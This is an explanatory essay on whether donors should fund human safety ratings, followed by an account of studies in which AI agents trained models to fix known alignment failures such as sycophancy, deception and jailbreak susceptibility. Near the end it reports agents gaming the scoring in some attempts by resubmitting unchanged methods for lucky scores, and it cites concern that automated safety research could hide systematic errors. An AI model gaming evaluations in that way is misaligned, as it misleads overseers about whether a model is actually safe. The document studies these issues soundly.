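Companies already spend heavily on ratings because ratings improve their products. A $1 million donation equals what Mercor alone pays its contractors in about six hours. If a company wants a set of safety ratings and can afford them, a donor who pays for them mostly saves the company money.

L Rudolf L and Putz argued that donors should usually fund safety teams and let them decide what to buy. A team that pays for ratings has to weigh them against another researcher or more computing. It may accept free ratings even if they are of little use, so a nonprofit supplier can survive for years without learning that nobody needs its ratings. After reading their post, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, removed the idea from its list of promising projects.

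A rough calculation supports this. Doubling the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $950,000 in wages, at two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour. If the best available curve for diminishing returns applied, the highest achievable gain would rise by about 2.4%. The same money would pay for about three years of one researcher's time at $150 an hour. Most research ideas fail, so those three years might produce nothing, but a successful method could improve many models.

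Donors can do more by paying for ratings that companies have little reason to buy or publish. A donor could fund a repeat of Meta's experiment on different amounts of safety data, with people scoring the answers, or pay for the comparison of assisted and unassisted ratings that was too expensive for CriticGPT's developers. Independent ratings could also test a company's safety claims or cover languages that bring in little revenue. All of these need many ratings, but someone has to design the study first, so a donor would be wise to find a researcher before paying raters.

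Good ratings could also make matters worse. The two main criticisms of RLHF are that it hides faults and that it speeds up AI development. L Rudolf L and Putz considered both but didn't think they outweighed the benefits of better data. 80,000 Hours was more cautious and advised people in this field to be ready to turn down projects that might do harm.

### When AI systems do the research

All these arguments assume that good researchers are scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project, safety researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far too few people to pursue all their promising research directions. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could make up for some of that shortage in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

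The researchers chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each failure in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

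On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

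For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and preserved the model's abilities.

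The contest was far from even, as the conditions show:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 methods per failure | 30 ideas across seven failures |
| Could revise after seeing a score | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |
| Deception gap closed | 85%, using the best method from each run | 20%, averaged over ideas from six people |

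The deception figures compare the agents' best work with people's average work. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that the strongest researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

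Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing used for training, while one person working a full eight hours cost $1,200. At that price, a developer can have the agents try many methods that a person would never have time to test.

The agents also did about as well without a human idea to start from, but they relied heavily on ideas people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. In the one test where Chen and colleagues took away the review of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%.

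In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons were meant to improve the whole assistant, while these examples targeted ten measured failures in a model that had already received some safety training. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fixing such failures mainly requires more ratings.

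These agents succeeded because people had already turned each failure into a test. A benchmark lets a developer specify the goal, run many attempts at once and check the results automatically, so this part of research has become almost as easy to buy as rating. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and that choice mattered because methods developed on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. The report's original title said automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later title dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

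Research without a clear test is harder to hand over to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then believe they had made a model safe when they hadn't. Agents can also exploit tests where they exist. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

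Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. One of their proposals is a tool that would automatically build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. That would make each discovery more valuable, but somebody still has to find the first examples. That person could be a rater, if the developer pays attention when raters report that something feels slightly off.
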